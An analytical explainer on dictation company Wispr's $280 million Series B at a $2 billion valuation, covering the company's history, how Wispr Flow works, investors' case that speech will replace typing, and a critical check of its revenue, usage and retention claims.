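# Wispr's $2 billion Series B and the bet that speech will replace the text box

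## The company, the product and the August 2026 round

Wispr is a San Francisco software company that makes Wispr Flow, an app that turns speech into cleaned-up text in whatever program the user is working in. Tanay Kothari, its chief executive, and Sahaj Garg, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2021. On 17 August 2026 Wispr announced that it had raised $280 million in a Series B round at a $2 billion valuation. Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that led the round, argues that AI models are now so good that typing is the slow part of using them. The valuation depends in large part on a forecast that people who have typed to their computers for decades will start talking to them.

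### The terms of the round

In a venture round, a private company raises cash by selling new shares to investors, which reduces the percentage of the company that existing shareholders own. Rounds are lettered in order. Series A is usually the first large round after the early "seed" money, and Series B comes next. One investor, the lead, negotiates the price and terms, usually buys the most new shares and often takes a board seat. The other investors join on the same terms.

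Wispr's announcement, *Our Series B, and what it means for you* (published under the name of its app, Wispr Flow), lists Notable Capital, NEA, Neo Ventures and 8VC as investors returning alongside Menlo, and Acrew, Forerunner, Goodwater, Peak XV and PLUS Capital as new ones. *Wispr raises $280M to power up natural speech-to-text using AI* (Dotson, 2026) adds MVP Ventures to the returning investors and Together Fund to the new ones, and VCCircle's *Peak XV, Together Fund join Wispr Flow's $280 mn funding round* (2026) also lists Activate. Twelve well-known athletes also invested, including the quarterback Joe Burrow, the snowboarder Shaun White and the basketball player Klay Thompson. Wispr said it has raised $361 million since its founding, but did not say how much each investor contributed.

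Menlo, which negotiated the price, already owned shares in Wispr, and its partner Matt Kraning already sat on the board. A higher price would raise the paper value of Menlo's older shares. The new investors had no earlier stake to protect and accepted the same price, which is some evidence that it was reasonable.

A valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of shares. The pre-money valuation counts only the shares that existed before the deal. The post-money valuation also counts the new ones, so it is higher by the amount raised. Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026), for example, described the coding start-up's valuation as "not including the investment", meaning pre-money. Neither Wispr nor the main press reports of its deal specified whether the $2 billion is pre-money or post-money. The only pre-money figure in circulation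 comes from AI CERTs, a weak source, which during the talks cited unnamed insiders for a value near $1.74 billion. That would make $2 billion the post-money valuation. But $1.74 billion is also $2 billion minus the roughly $260 million that the press then expected Wispr to raise, so someone may have calculated it from those two figures.

It is unclear whether the $2 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. If it is post-money, the new investors bought 14% of a company worth $1.72 billion before their investment. If it is pre-money, they bought about 12%, and Wispr is now worth $2.28 billion. The difference also affects the common claim in the coverage that Wispr's value nearly tripled from the $700 million of its previous round. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes that $700 million as post-money. Leaving aside any other shares issued between the rounds, the value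 of the existing shares rose 2.9-fold, close to a tripling, if the $2 billion is pre-money, but only 2.5-fold if it is post-money.

### From silent speech to dictation

Wispr set out to build a wearable device for silent speech before it turned to dictation software. Its founders, Kothari and Garg, met in a Stanford dormitory on their first day of college, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Wispr talks its way to a $2 billion valuation*, the Fortune article that broke the news of the round. Kothari had wanted since childhood to build something like JARVIS, the talking computer in the *Iron Man* films. By 2021 large language models made it plausible that people would soon talk to their devices, but Kothari (2025) recalled in *Go with the Flow* foreseeing that nobody would have any privacy and everybody would disturb everybody else. The founders' device was meant to avoid this by picking up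 the signals that the body produces when a person forms words without voicing them, and converting those signals into text or an artificial voice.

The venture firm NEA invested that year, after Kraning had introduced it to the founders. *Wispr AI* (Papadopoulos, Schoen and Worland, 2021) explains that NEA expected a device that would spare people from clicking, typing or speaking. It argues for such a device partly on the grounds that talking to Siri or Alexa in a busy public place is awkward. Flow, the product that NEA and the other investors now value at $2 billion, instead requires people to talk to their devices.

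Kothari says that after three years, a team of 40 had working headphones that turned silent speech into a voice resembling the wearer's own. Connecting them to ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa caused problems because what people say in their heads rambles, so the team wrote software called Project Flow to organize it. After watching two other AI gadgets, Humane's AI Pin and Rabbit's pocket companion, launch and fail, Kothari also came to doubt that consumers would buy the headphones.

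Garg (2026), in *The Master Plan*, tells the story a little differently. The team found that they did not want to use voice even in a closed room, although privacy was supposed to be the obstacle. They then built an assistant that could book a restaurant and send the calendar invitation. It worked, but Garg had a use for it only once every few weeks, which was too seldom to form a habit. The team's own behaviour changed only when they built accurate dictation, which people can use whenever they write a message. Both founders wrote their accounts after the product had succeeded, but a founder has little reason to invent his own team's reluctance to use voice.

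Wispr had stopped all work on the device by 18 July 2024, and later that month it went from 40 employees to five. It had planned to release Flow in January 2025, but Kothari brought the date forward and the app came out on 1 October 2024.

### The earlier rounds

Menlo Ventures led the $30 million Series A, which it announced on 24 June 2025 in *Why We're Betting Wispr Will Kill the Keyboard* (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Kraning joined the board at that point, after helping the founders part-time for nearly four years. He had also been an early angel investor, according to TechCrunch's *Wispr Flow raises $30M from Menlo Ventures for its AI-powered dictation app* (Mehta, 2025).

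Five months later, Wispr raised a second, smaller part of the same round, which investors call an extension (or, in this case, a Series A2). Kothari (2025), in *Wispr Raises new funding, to Build the Voice OS*, announced on 20 November that Notable Capital had led an investment of $25 million, that its partner Hans Tung would join the board, and that Wispr had raised $81 million in total. Subtracting the two 2025 investments leaves about $26 million for the earlier period, which covers the years of the silent-speech device. The extension valued the company at $700 million, a figure that Outlook Business' *Wispr Flow raised $280 million in a Series B round* attributes to Reuters.

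News of the Series B leaked three months before the announcement. On 12 May, Briefs' *Wispr Is In Talks To Raise At A $2 Billion Price Tag* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of the talks. Two weeks later, Rajan (2026), in *Peak XV, Activate to back Wispr Flow at $2-bn valuation*, summarised an Economic Times story that put the round at about $260 million. The final round was $20 million larger, at the same $2 billion valuation.

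Some of the August coverage got this history wrong. The Next Web's *Wispr raised $280mn at $2bn to argue the text box is finished* says Menlo also led the previous round, but Kothari's November post names Notable Capital as the lead, and Menlo led the round before that. Garfinkle wrote that Wispr had raised money "just six months ago", while Outlook Business, following Reuters, counted nine months. Nine is right, give or take three days. Wispr could not have raised a sizeable undisclosed round in February, because the $81 million of November and the $280 million of August add up to exactly the $361 million that Wispr reports.

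The six-month figure probably came from Wispr's own publicity. Pulse 2.0's *Wispr Raises $280 Million At $2 Billion Valuation*, which reads like a close paraphrase of a press release, also places the new round six months after the Series A2. Six months after November is May, when the talks became public, so the company may have been counting to the agreement rather than the announcement, though this is a guess. Wispr is generally imprecise about such dates. Kothari wrote in a November post that the extension came four months after the Series A, but the gap was nearly five months, and the August announcement moves the Series A from June to May.

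### How Flow works

To dictate with Wispr Flow on a computer, the user clicks into a text field, such as an email, a document or ChatGPT's message box, then holds down a key, speaks, and lets go. The key is Fn on a Mac and Ctrl together with the Windows key on a PC, according to Wispr Flow's *Your first dictation*. On an iPhone, Flow is an alternative keyboard with a microphone button, and on Android it is a bubble that floats over the screen. A hands-free mode lets the user dictate without holding the key and stops recording after 20 minutes.

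The app records the audio and sends it to Wispr's servers, where two kinds of model process it in turn. *Technical Challenges Behind Flow* (Garg, 2025) describes both. A speech recognition model converts the sound into words. This is harder than it seems, because the sound alone is often not enough to tell what a person said. Garg gives the example of a recording of a single word, which nobody can identify with confidence without knowing the speaker's voice, the subjects that person usually talks about and the surrounding text. A personal dictionary of names and jargon helps with some of this, and Canto, the company's first in-house speech recognition model, is meant to help with more. Wispr previewed Canto with the round.

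A large language model then edits the transcript. It removes the "ums", corrects the grammar and adds punctuation. It also has to work out what the speaker meant to send. In a practice message on Wispr Flow's website, the speaker proposes meeting "at 6pm, actually no, 7pm". A flawless transcript would contain both times, but the friend receiving the message should see only the second. To help with this step, Flow also reads the thread the user is replying to, takes in what is on the screen and adapts to how that user writes, according to *Why We Backed Wispr*. Rosenthal, Kolodny and colleagues wrote that piece as partners at Acrew, one of the new investors, so they have a stake in the product, though several of them had paid for it themselves before Acrew considered investing.

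Garg wrote that users expect the finished text within 700 milliseconds of when they stop speaking and lose patience after that. The targets are under 200 milliseconds each for speech recognition and the language model, and at most 200 for the trip across the network, wherever the user is. That leaves about 100 milliseconds for everything else. The limit makes it hard to choose a model size, because larger models tend to make fewer mistakes but take longer to run, and a mistake delays the user far more than a short wait does.

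Finally, Flow pastes the text at the cursor using the computer's clipboard, then restores what the user had copied before. Wispr Flow's *Use Flow hands-free* lists some exceptions, such as files and PDFs on a Mac. Almost any program accepts pasted text, so Flow can work nearly everywhere without an arrangement with each program's maker.

If the user corrects the text, Wispr tries to learn from the correction. The software has to detect the edit, determine whether it fixes a mistake or reflects a change of mind, and apply it next time only where it fits. Garg's stated goal is that nobody should have to correct the same mistake more than twice. In March 2026, Garg said the company was still training models to do this.

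### What it costs

Flow is free up to a weekly word limit, which anyone who dictates daily will reach quickly. On Mac and Windows, the app slows down after 2,000 words and blocks dictation at 5,000, according to Wispr Flow's *Flow plans and what's included*. The two thresholds are 2,500 and 3,000 words on Android, but only 550 and 750 on the iPhone, which is a few minutes of talking.

| Plan | Paid monthly | Paid yearly |
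|---|---|---|
| Pro, for individuals and teams | $15 per user | $144 per user ($12 a month) |
| Growth, dictation only | $23 per user | $216 per user ($18 a month) |
| Growth with meeting notes | $33 per user | $312 per user ($26 a month) |
| Enterprise | by negotiation | by negotiation |

These are list prices in the United States. Pro removes the word limit. Growth adds features IT departments tend to ask for, such as single sign-on and organisation-wide privacy settings. Enterprise adds custom contracts and managed installation. Students get half off Pro, according to Wispr Flow's *Pricing*.

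### What the money is for

Wispr has not published a budget for the $280 million, but it has said that the first and largest part will go into accuracy, which it measures by the zero-edit rate, the share of dictations that users leave unchanged. A new research group, the Wispr Advanced Interfaces Lab, is doing part of this work. Ariya Rastrow, a founding member of the team behind Amazon's Alexa who later worked on AI models at Meta, leads the lab. Kothari told the press that the money would also pay for hiring researchers and engineers and launching new products.

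In March 2026 Garg set out a three-phase plan that starts with reliable dictation. In the second phase, Flow would also carry out spoken requests and keep track of half-formed thoughts. In the third, Wispr wants to sell hardware again, this time a smart ring with a small touchpad and a microphone that could pick up speech too quiet for people nearby to hear. Wispr wants its own device partly because Flow runs on operating systems that belong to Apple, Google and Microsoft, any of which could restrict it or favour a dictation feature of its own. Garg calls full dependence on them an existential risk for a company that wants a billion users. With the ring, Wispr would also return to its 2021 problem of how to talk to a computer with other people in the room. Garg wrote in 2025 that Flow already coped fairly well with very quiet speech, though it made more errors than at normal volume.

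## Why the investors expect speech to replace typing

On the day of the announcement, Matt Kraning, the Menlo partner on Wispr's board, published his reasons for the investment. The Next Web quotes him as writing that the leading AI labs have produced "superhuman AI intelligences" but not "delightful and effective human interfaces". In a press statement carried by Pulse 2.0, he called typing into a text box "a tax on thought". He told Garfinkle by email that "it isn't a dictation market". He thinks people pay to avoid typing, so Wispr competes with workflow software, meeting software and eventually the text box in front of every AI model.

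Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI models are capable enough. The labs "have mostly solved intelligence".
2. Ordinary people struggle to tell the models what they want.
3. Typing is the main obstacle.
4. Speech removes the obstacle, as long as the software can work out what the speaker meant.
5. Anyone can add transcription as a feature, but acting on a speaker's intent takes a dedicated company.

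Kraning concludes that such a company will own whatever replaces the text box, and that Wispr is the one.

The Next Web called the text box "finished" in its headline. Kraning says Wispr is building "what comes after the text box", a phrase that gives no date. Fourteen months earlier, when Menlo Ventures led the Series A, he argued instead against the keyboard, saying that this tool from the mechanical era was holding people back and that average typing speeds had fallen as people moved to phones. He also wrote that the average person types for five hours a day and that Flow would cut this to three, saving 21 days a year. The 21-day figure is right for about 250 working days a year, but five hours of typing a day seems high for anyone who doesn't work at a screen.

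Menlo and Kraning, who make this case, own shares in Wispr, and Menlo was also an early investor in Anthropic, as Forlini (2026) noted in Fortune. A post on Menlo's website is titled *Tripling Down on Anthropic*. The claim that the labs have solved intelligence makes both investments look good. The claim that they have failed at interfaces is less convenient for Menlo, because Anthropic is one of those labs and is working on voice input itself. That makes the second claim a little more credible coming from Menlo, though Wispr still benefits from it.

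### Have the labs "mostly solved" intelligence?

"Superhuman" is a fair word for what AI models can now do in parts of mathematics. In November 2026, three months after Kraning's post, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field. According to Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof suggests that "solved" was premature in August, since the models could evidently still improve considerably.

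A more intelligent model is also not always more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one expert user's opinion, but voice input would not fix the problem it describes. If a model handles a clear request badly, the lab has to improve the model, whether the request was spoken or typed.

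Kraning's argument works even if intelligence isn't solved, as long as models are good enough for a better way of instructing them to be useful, which seems true. It is harder to say how further progress would affect the value of speech. A more capable model can fill in more from a short request, which leaves less to type, but it can also take on larger jobs, which need longer instructions. The bet on speech depends on the second effect being larger.

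### Is typing the obstacle?

Wispr's technology chief, Sahaj Garg, makes a more specific version of the argument. LinearB's *Breaking the keyboard bottleneck*, which draws on an interview with him, describes the problem as how quickly people can get the right context from their heads into the systems that need it. This is plausible for a programmer who has to explain a complicated change to a coding agent, but less so for someone asking a one-line question.

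Others who agree that the interface is the bottleneck have drawn different conclusions. In *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck*, Haldar describes running into limits as a heavy user of agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He blames the chat format, now the standard way to manage many agents at once. Speaking into the same chat would fill it faster without changing the format. *Memory Is the Interface*, by the venture firm GV, calls voice "only half of the equation" because most AI systems don't retain what users have told them. A system with a good memory would need less explanation, spoken or typed.

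In *Advancing HCI*, Nandi (2026), one of Wispr's engineers, also describes a problem that has little to do with typing. A person with a thought must decide whether it is a text, an email or a calendar reminder, then find the right app, tab and text box. Sometimes the easiest way to explain something is to point at it on the screen, which means taking a screenshot, drawing on it and pasting it into a message. Flow users don't have to type, but they still have to choose the text box and click into it.

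Speech also adds its own sources of ambiguity. Garg discusses them in SE Radio's *Sahaj Garg on Designing for Ambiguity in Human Input*, where he distinguishes ambiguity that a system can reduce from ambiguity inherent in the input. Someone who hasn't decided what to ask for won't necessarily be clearer out loud. Wispr hopes to make use of what such people say anyway. Garg's plan for the company puts requests on a spectrum from "Book a dinner at 7", which software can carry out directly, to musings about reorganising a department, which the software would store, connect with other thoughts and eventually turn into proposals. He thinks most of what people say falls in between, and that nobody has built software for it.

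### Three claims about the text box

Talk of the end of the text box conflates three claims. The most modest is that people will speak instead of typing, but their words will still go into a text box. Menlo made this claim in 2025, and it is the only one of the three that Flow's dictation now serves, since Flow needs text boxes for its output. Forerunner, another shareholder, hopes in *Investing in Wispr* that Flow will become the "definitive input layer" between people and technology, which could also happen without text boxes disappearing.

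A bolder claim is that software will carry out spoken requests with no text in between, which is the natural reading of "what comes after the text box". This would take Wispr into a much larger market than dictation, but it is still a research project.

The remaining claim, that the text box might lose importance because agents act before anyone prompts them, has little to do with speech. In December 2025 Marc Andrusko of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the input box would disappear as the main interface for AI applications by 2026. *Voice is the Gateway Drug to Next-Gen AI* (Crook, 2026) quotes this prediction in support of voice, although the quoted sentence doesn't mention voice. Taken literally, the prediction failed. Crook conceded in August 2026 that "the input box is not gone", but maintained that developers no longer design their products around it. Haldar, by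 contrast, observed that software companies such as Linear, PostHog and Attio had converged on a layout with a chat box in the middle.

If agents began acting unprompted on a large scale, people would have less to type or dictate, which would hurt Flow unless Wispr supplied the agents. Growth in dictation is evidence that people will speak into text boxes, but it is little evidence that they will trust software to act on what they say.

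### Voice-to-outcome and the case against the transcript

Menlo uses the term "voice-to-outcome" for software that carries out a spoken request instead of only writing it down. The Wispr Advanced Interfaces Lab, headed by chief scientist Ariya Rastrow, is responsible for building it. In *Introducing Wispr Advanced Interfaces Lab*, a July 2026 post for Wispr, Rastrow recalls the 2014 launch of Amazon's Alexa as magical. But a decade later, people still used voice assistants mainly for weather, music, timers, reminders and news. He thinks the assistants recognized speech well enough but failed because they could not determine what people wanted, a problem he now regards as largely solved.

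Most voice systems still use a chain of three models. One turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third reads the reply aloud. Rastrow says this design was right for the last decade but will be wrong for the next. One reason he gives is that the meaning of a request depends on things outside the audio, such as the document the speaker is editing, the people involved and earlier conversations. He also thinks users often need something other than a reply in words. In his example, an engineer asks what changed in the last 24 hours that could have slowed down a service. The system gathers the logs and recent code changes, then assembles a screen with a timeline, graphs and a ranked list of suspected causes.

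On its page about the lab, Wispr shortens this to "voice in, UI (user interface) out". The lab's other aims are speech models that use long context and memory, software that sends each request to the most suitable AI model, and help offered before the user asks.

A system can do all of this and still use a transcript. A language model can receive the transcript along with the screen's contents, as Flow's already does, and can produce a chart or an action from text. Rastrow's argument is strong against a chain that passes along only words, but weaker against using transcripts at all.

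The better case for dropping transcripts is that they leave out tone and hesitation, which an end-to-end model could use because it takes in the sound directly. Someone who says "book it for… Thursday?" may want advice, but the transcript "book it for Thursday" reads as an instruction. Flow removes such hesitations on purpose. Errors also compound when one model passes its output to another. If the speech model gets 95% of requests right, and the language model correctly handles 95% of those but can't repair the rest, only about 90% come out right overall. An end-to-end model could keep two readings of an unclear word open until the rest of the request shows which is right.

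Some companies are already building models that process speech without converting it to text. Boson AI, a start-up led by the former Amazon scientist Alex Smola, was preparing to release a speech-to-speech model in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Newcomer's *Customer Support & Dictation Loom Large*, on a gathering of voice start-ups, says that chains of models linked by text were still dominant, though everyone was watching speech-to-speech models. Rastrow wants something different from both, since he objects that the rest of the industry builds machines that talk back.

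Without a transcript, the user has no text to check. If Flow gets a word wrong, the user can see and correct it before sending the message. If software acts on a misheard request, the user finds out afterwards. NEA, an early investor in Wispr, warned in 2021 that small errors by voice assistants could send a message to the wrong person. A voice-to-outcome system could write out its interpretation of the request and ask for confirmation, but then the user would be reading again, and the system might still do something different from what it wrote.

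So far the lab has stayed within the chain. Wispr's *Canto* (2026), which describes the lab's first model, reports that researchers trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, then rewarded it for complete transcripts close to a reference. Wispr published this eight weeks after Rastrow's post. Improving the current product is consistent with planning another, but voice-to-outcome is still a plan.

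### Editing and messy speech

Acrew's partners reached the same investment by a different argument. Rosenthal and colleagues think that the speech recognition industry spent a decade improving the wrong number, word accuracy. People who dictate a message don't compare it with a perfect transcript. They look at whether they can press send. Menlo had illustrated the problem in 2025: if software gets 98% of words right, an 80-word message will contain a mistake about 80% of the time. (The chance of no mistake is 0.98 multiplied by itself 80 times, or about 20%, if errors are independent.)

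Acrew divides the remaining edits into misheard words and mistakes that context should have prevented. It says that Canto will deal with the misheard words and that Flow already solves the context mistakes. Acrew is a shareholder, and its claim about Flow is generous, since Wispr was still training models to learn from corrections in March. Still, Acrew's argument assumes much less than Kraning's. However intelligent AI models are, and whether or not the text box survives, it requires only that people have to edit Flow's text less than that of its rivals, which can be tested.

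Crook, who writes for the venture firm Betaworks, takes nearly the opposite view. Computers could already recognize speech, but now the AI that receives the words can make sense of them even when they are disordered. Crook says this change "has nothing to do with transcription accuracy". People typing a request tend to skip to the conclusion, while people talking also reveal the question they started with, their first guess and the evidence for it. Crook thinks an AI model can use this context. Betaworks has a stake in voice too, through its investment in Sandbar, a potential competitor to Wispr. Sandbar is making an AI ring, a kind of device that Wispr also plans to sell.

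Acrew and Crook can both be right, because they have different readers in mind. A colleague does not want to read three minutes of thinking aloud, so software that tidies it up is worth paying for. A capable AI model can cope with the untidy version. But Crook's view is awkward for Menlo, because it implies that Flow's editing matters least for talking to AI, the use Kraning emphasises. If Crook is right, a free dictation tool that makes a few more mistakes might do almost as well there. Names and technical terms are the most likely exception, since a model may be unable to recover them once they have been transcribed wrongly.

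### The case for text

Typing has advantages over voice that better speech recognition would not remove. In *Time to Hang up on Voice*, a column from the days of the Moto 360 smartwatch, Lessin argued that voice would not become the future of interface design even as the technology improved.

One advantage of typing is that it is silent. Acrew's partners now whisper to their devices around the office, which they admit "looks a little ridiculous". Two weeks before the announcement, Forlini reported that Menlo, which led the round, had put dictation microphones on four desks and that "a few" of its investors were "voice-pilled", meaning fully converted. By the firm's own description, the converts were a minority.

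A writer can also revise a message before anyone sees it. Crook thinks people lose context when typing forces them to compress their thoughts, but people often write things down to work out what they mean. Flow keeps most of this advantage because the text stays in the box until the user sends it, while voice-to-outcome would lose some of it.

Finally, people can skim text and return to it later, whereas listeners have to wait for the end of the sentence. Wispr's lab agrees with the sceptics on this point and advises designers on its page, "Don't default to voice out." Crook accepts that a screen provides "receipts" that a spoken exchange lacks, which matters when a model makes something up. Crook also recommends text for the early work of making agents reliable. Newcomer found the enthusiasts divided as well. Some saw voice as a return to natural communication, while others wanted to combine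 it with screens or keep it for situations such as driving.

The main argument for speech is speed, but its advocates disagree about how much faster it is than typing. Rastrow says people speak four to five times as fast as they type, Crook's figures imply about 2.5 times, and Forerunner wrote "10+ orders of magnitude", which would be at least ten billion times.

### Why a specialist would win

Even if speech does replace typing, the profits could go to Apple, Google, Microsoft or one of the AI labs. Kraning answers that transcription alone is just a feature, and that this is why free dictation never caught on. Acrew gives a more concrete reason to expect Wispr to keep its lead: the data it collects from corrections. When users who have agreed to share their data fix a mistake, Wispr can see what they were trying to say, in which app and conversation, and what the software got wrong. Competitors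 can easily buy clean recordings made in a quiet room, but they can't easily buy this correction data.

Users' corrections give Wispr a real advantage, but it may not last. As Flow improves, each user will make fewer corrections, so Wispr will collect fewer unless its number of users grows fast enough to make up the difference. Apple and Google, which make the standard keyboards on most phones, could also collect corrections from far more people if those people agreed. Rastrow sees another advantage in Wispr's ability to send each request to whichever company's model handles it best, while a lab has a reason to prefer its own. But Wispr would then depend on suppliers that also compete with it.

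Specialists can copy one another, too. Wispr launched a meeting notetaker in August 2026, and in late October Granola, known for meeting notes, added dictation. Mehta (2026) reports in *Granola and Wispr are fighting for your Fn key* that both apps responded to the same key, so some people who had both saw their words appear twice. Wispr emailed its users instructions for turning off Granola's dictation. One recipient hadn't known Granola offered it, and responded by turning it on and cancelling Flow. A single cancellation proves little, but that user evidently regarded dictation as a feature of another app rather than a separate product.

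## What the company's own figures say about the price

Wispr gave no revenue figure with its Series B, but it said revenue had grown by more than 150% in each of the last four quarters. Garfinkle and Pulse 2.0 attribute the claim to the company, and Rosenthal and colleagues, who invested, repeat it. Menlo put the growth at more than 30 times in a year, according to The Next Web. If that growth lasts, $2 billion could look cheap within a few quarters.

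### How fast revenue grew

Revenue that grows by 150% a quarter becomes 2.5 times as large each quarter and about 39 times as large after four, which fits Menlo's figure. Two other readings of Wispr's claim give growth far below 30-fold. If Wispr meant that each quarter's revenue was 150% of the previous quarter's, revenue grew only about fivefold over the year. If it was comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, as listed companies usually do, annual growth was about 2.5-fold.

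The quarterly growth figure doesn't quite match Menlo's figure of thirtyfold growth in a year, though. Growth of more than 150% every quarter compounds to more than 39-fold in a year, and an investor would normally cite the higher number. Thirtyfold growth requires only 134% a quarter. Menlo may have used a slightly different twelve months or rounded down.

Kothari made a similar claim in November 2025, saying Flow had grown 40% a month since June, according to TechCrunch's *As its voice dictation app takes off, Wispr secures $25M*. Growth at that rate compounds to 174% over three months. If he was talking about revenue, this closely matches what Wispr said the following August.

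All these figures come from Wispr or its shareholders, so they don't independently confirm one another. But investors usually inspect a company's accounts before putting in this much money, and lying to them about revenue would be fraud. The growth is therefore probably real, though it is much harder to tell how many dollars it amounts to.

### What $2 billion implies about revenue

Two older revenue figures give a rough starting point. Wispr has reported revenue of about $3.8 million for the period from July 2024 to July 2025. GetLatka's *Wispr Flow revenue, valuation & funding*, a page on a site that tracks private companies, estimates that revenue was running at about $10 million a year in October 2025, but the page is a weak source. It puts Wispr's total funding at $315 million, while the company reports $361 million. The lower figure equals the sum of the two 2025 investments and the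 $260 million that the press expected in May, so GetLatka probably takes its funding data from news reports.

If revenue was running at $10 million a year in October 2025 and grew 150% a quarter, it would have reached about $156 million by July 2026. Multiplying the $3.8 million by 39 gives a similar $148 million, although the $3.8 million is a full-year total rather than a current rate. But any error in the starting figure grows at the same rate as revenue. Starting from $5 million gives $78 million, and starting from $15 million gives $234 million. It is safer to treat Wispr's current revenue as unknown and consider what the price would mean at different levels of revenue.

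Investors often compare a software company's valuation with its annual recurring revenue, which is its current subscription income projected over twelve months. The table shows this comparison for three possible revenue levels. It also shows what revenue would have been a year earlier (each level divided by 39) and how many subscribers each level would require at $144 a year, the price of Flow's Pro plan.

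| Annual recurring revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue | Revenue a year earlier | Subscribers at $144 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40 | $1.3 million | 350,000 |
| $100 million | 20 | $2.6 million | 690,000 |
| $200 million | 10 | $5.1 million | 1.4 million |

The subscriber numbers are rough, because some companies pay more than $144 per user and students pay less. With 39-fold growth, the first two rows would put revenue a year earlier below the $3.8 million Wispr reported, so they would require slower growth. If the $2 billion doesn't include the new money, the multiples rise to about 46, 23 and 11.

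Even a multiple of 40 isn't absurd for a company growing this fast. At the same price, one more quarter of 150% growth would bring it down to 16. But a revenue multiple leaves out costs. Sacra notes that Wispr pays for cloud servers and for other suppliers' language models, and that its costs rise with use. The heaviest users are the best evidence for the bet on speech, but they are also the most expensive to serve, and Pro subscribers pay a flat fee however much they dictate.

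### Checking the claims against the word count

In its August announcement, Wispr said that people had dictated more than 60 billion words with its app. On 30 October it announced 100 billion, as Mehta reported. That is about 40 billion words in 74 days, or about 540 million a day.

That total could come from about 540,000 people dictating 1,000 words a day each, which takes roughly seven minutes of talking, or from 2.7 million people dictating 200 words each. Wispr says only that it has "millions" of users. If it has three million, they average 180 words a day, or 1,260 a week, which is less than the 2,000 words a week that Flow allows free on a computer. Use is surely uneven, and a minority of heavy users, who have the most reason to pay, probably accounts for most of the words.

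The word count gives a rough check on the table. At $200 million of revenue, Wispr would need 1.4 million subscribers at the Pro price. Even if those subscribers dictated every word, they would average about 390 words a day, not far above the free allowance. That could happen, since the allowance on the iPhone is much smaller and some people pay for software they hardly use. But revenue of $50 million or $100 million fits the word count better, because subscribers would then average up to about 1,560 or 780 words a day, respectively.

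The totals also give an estimate of growth, because when daily use grows at a steady rate, the running total grows at the same rate. Flow's total rose by two thirds in 74 days, or about 88% a quarter. At 150% a quarter, it would have more than doubled, to about 126 billion.

A slowdown after the funding round wouldn't fully explain the difference. If dictation had grown by 150% in each of the four quarters before the round, people would have been dictating nearly 600 million words a day by mid-August, more than the average for the following ten weeks. So unless dictation then fell, it must have been growing more slowly than revenue even before August.

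Wispr's revenue can grow faster than use for a while, as more free users start paying or companies buy more expensive plans. Once everyone willing to pay is paying, further growth depends on new users, more use or higher prices.

The figure of 540 million words a day is best treated as a ceiling. The August total was "more than" 60 billion, and a higher starting point would lower both the daily average and the growth rate. Wispr also changed its wording, from words people had "written" in August to words "transcribed" in October, so the later total may include "ums" and false starts that Flow removes. It may also include meetings, since Wispr launched its notetaker in August. An hour of conversation can run to 9,000 words, so if meetings are included, dictation grew even more slowly.

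### How many customers Wispr has

The number of business customers varies more than tenfold between accounts of the same round.

| Count | Given by | What it might include |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 enterprises | Wispr Flow | Larger organisations where at least one person uses Flow |
| Tens of thousands of paying businesses | Menlo, relayed by The Next Web | Businesses where at least one person has a paid plan |
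| 100,000 businesses | Garfinkle | Businesses of any size where someone uses Flow, paid or free |
| More than 125,000 businesses | Pulse 2.0 | The same, from a later or looser count |

The right-hand column is guesswork, but the counts can all be true if they measure different things. None of them shows how many organisations have bought Flow for their staff. *Wispr Raises $280M to Expand Voice AI Beyond Dictation* (Carey, 2026) notes that Wispr's own figures don't show how many of the organisations pay or have formally rolled the product out.

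An earlier figure suggests that far fewer than 10,000 enterprises have signed contracts. In November 2025, TechCrunch reported that Wispr had signed 125 enterprise customers. If "more than 10,000 enterprises" meant signed contracts, their number would have grown 80-fold in nine months, much faster than revenue. That is hard to believe of a company that, by Kraning's account, had spread through most of the Fortune 500 before it had "a sales team to speak of". If contracts had grown at the same rate as revenue, there would have been about 2,000 by August.

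It is easy to have users at most of the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies, because these companies have so many employees and a single one with a free account may be enough to count. Wispr had users at 270 of them in November 2025 and at almost all of them by August 2026. Otter.ai, a meeting-transcription company, claims teams at more than 86% of the Fortune 500, according to *Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth* (Dina, 2026).

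An employee who pays for Wispr monthly can easily cancel. Mehta points out that companies tend to commit for longer, and he thinks selling to them may be the opportunity for voice apps. If most of Wispr's revenue comes from individuals, the price depends heavily on whether they keep subscribing.

### Do users stay, and do they stop typing?

Forerunner, one of the new investors, gives the most impressive figures on users' habits. It says that more than 70% of users remain after 12 months, and that the median user dictates half of their text by month four and 72% by month five.

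Retention is the share of users who still use or pay for a product after a given time, so it depends on whom the company counts as a user. Forerunner doesn't define the term. Keeping 70% of everyone who ever opened a free app would be extraordinary, while keeping 70% of those who had already used it for a few weeks, or had paid for it, would be good but much less surprising. If the figure counts subscriptions, anyone who paid for a year in advance remains a subscriber for that year whether or not they dictate.

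The 12-month figure also covers only people who started using Flow at least a year ago. Those early users make up less than 3% of today's total if the number of users grew 39-fold with revenue, or 8% if it grew at the pace of the word count in the autumn, about 12-fold a year. They had looked for a dictation app, or heard about one from a friend, before most people knew Flow existed, so they are probably keener on it than the people joining now.

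The 72% figure may have a different problem. People who don't take to dictation stop using the app, and if the calculation leaves them out, the median rises even if nobody else changes their habits. Suppose 100 people install Flow, of whom 30 speak 5% of their text, 25 speak 40%, and 45 speak 72%. The median is 40%. If the 30 light users quit and the other 70 carry on as before, the median among those who remain is 72%. Counting the 30 who quit as speaking nothing would keep it at 40%.

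This example is invented, and nothing proves that Wispr calculated its figure this way. But a jump from 50% to 72% in one month is steep for a habit that took about four months to reach 50%, and one possible explanation is that light users left. The claim would still be impressive. If 70% of all new users stay and half of those speak at least 72% of their text, then at least 35 of every 100 people who try Flow end up speaking most of what they write. This calculation assumes that both figures refer to the same users, which is not clear.

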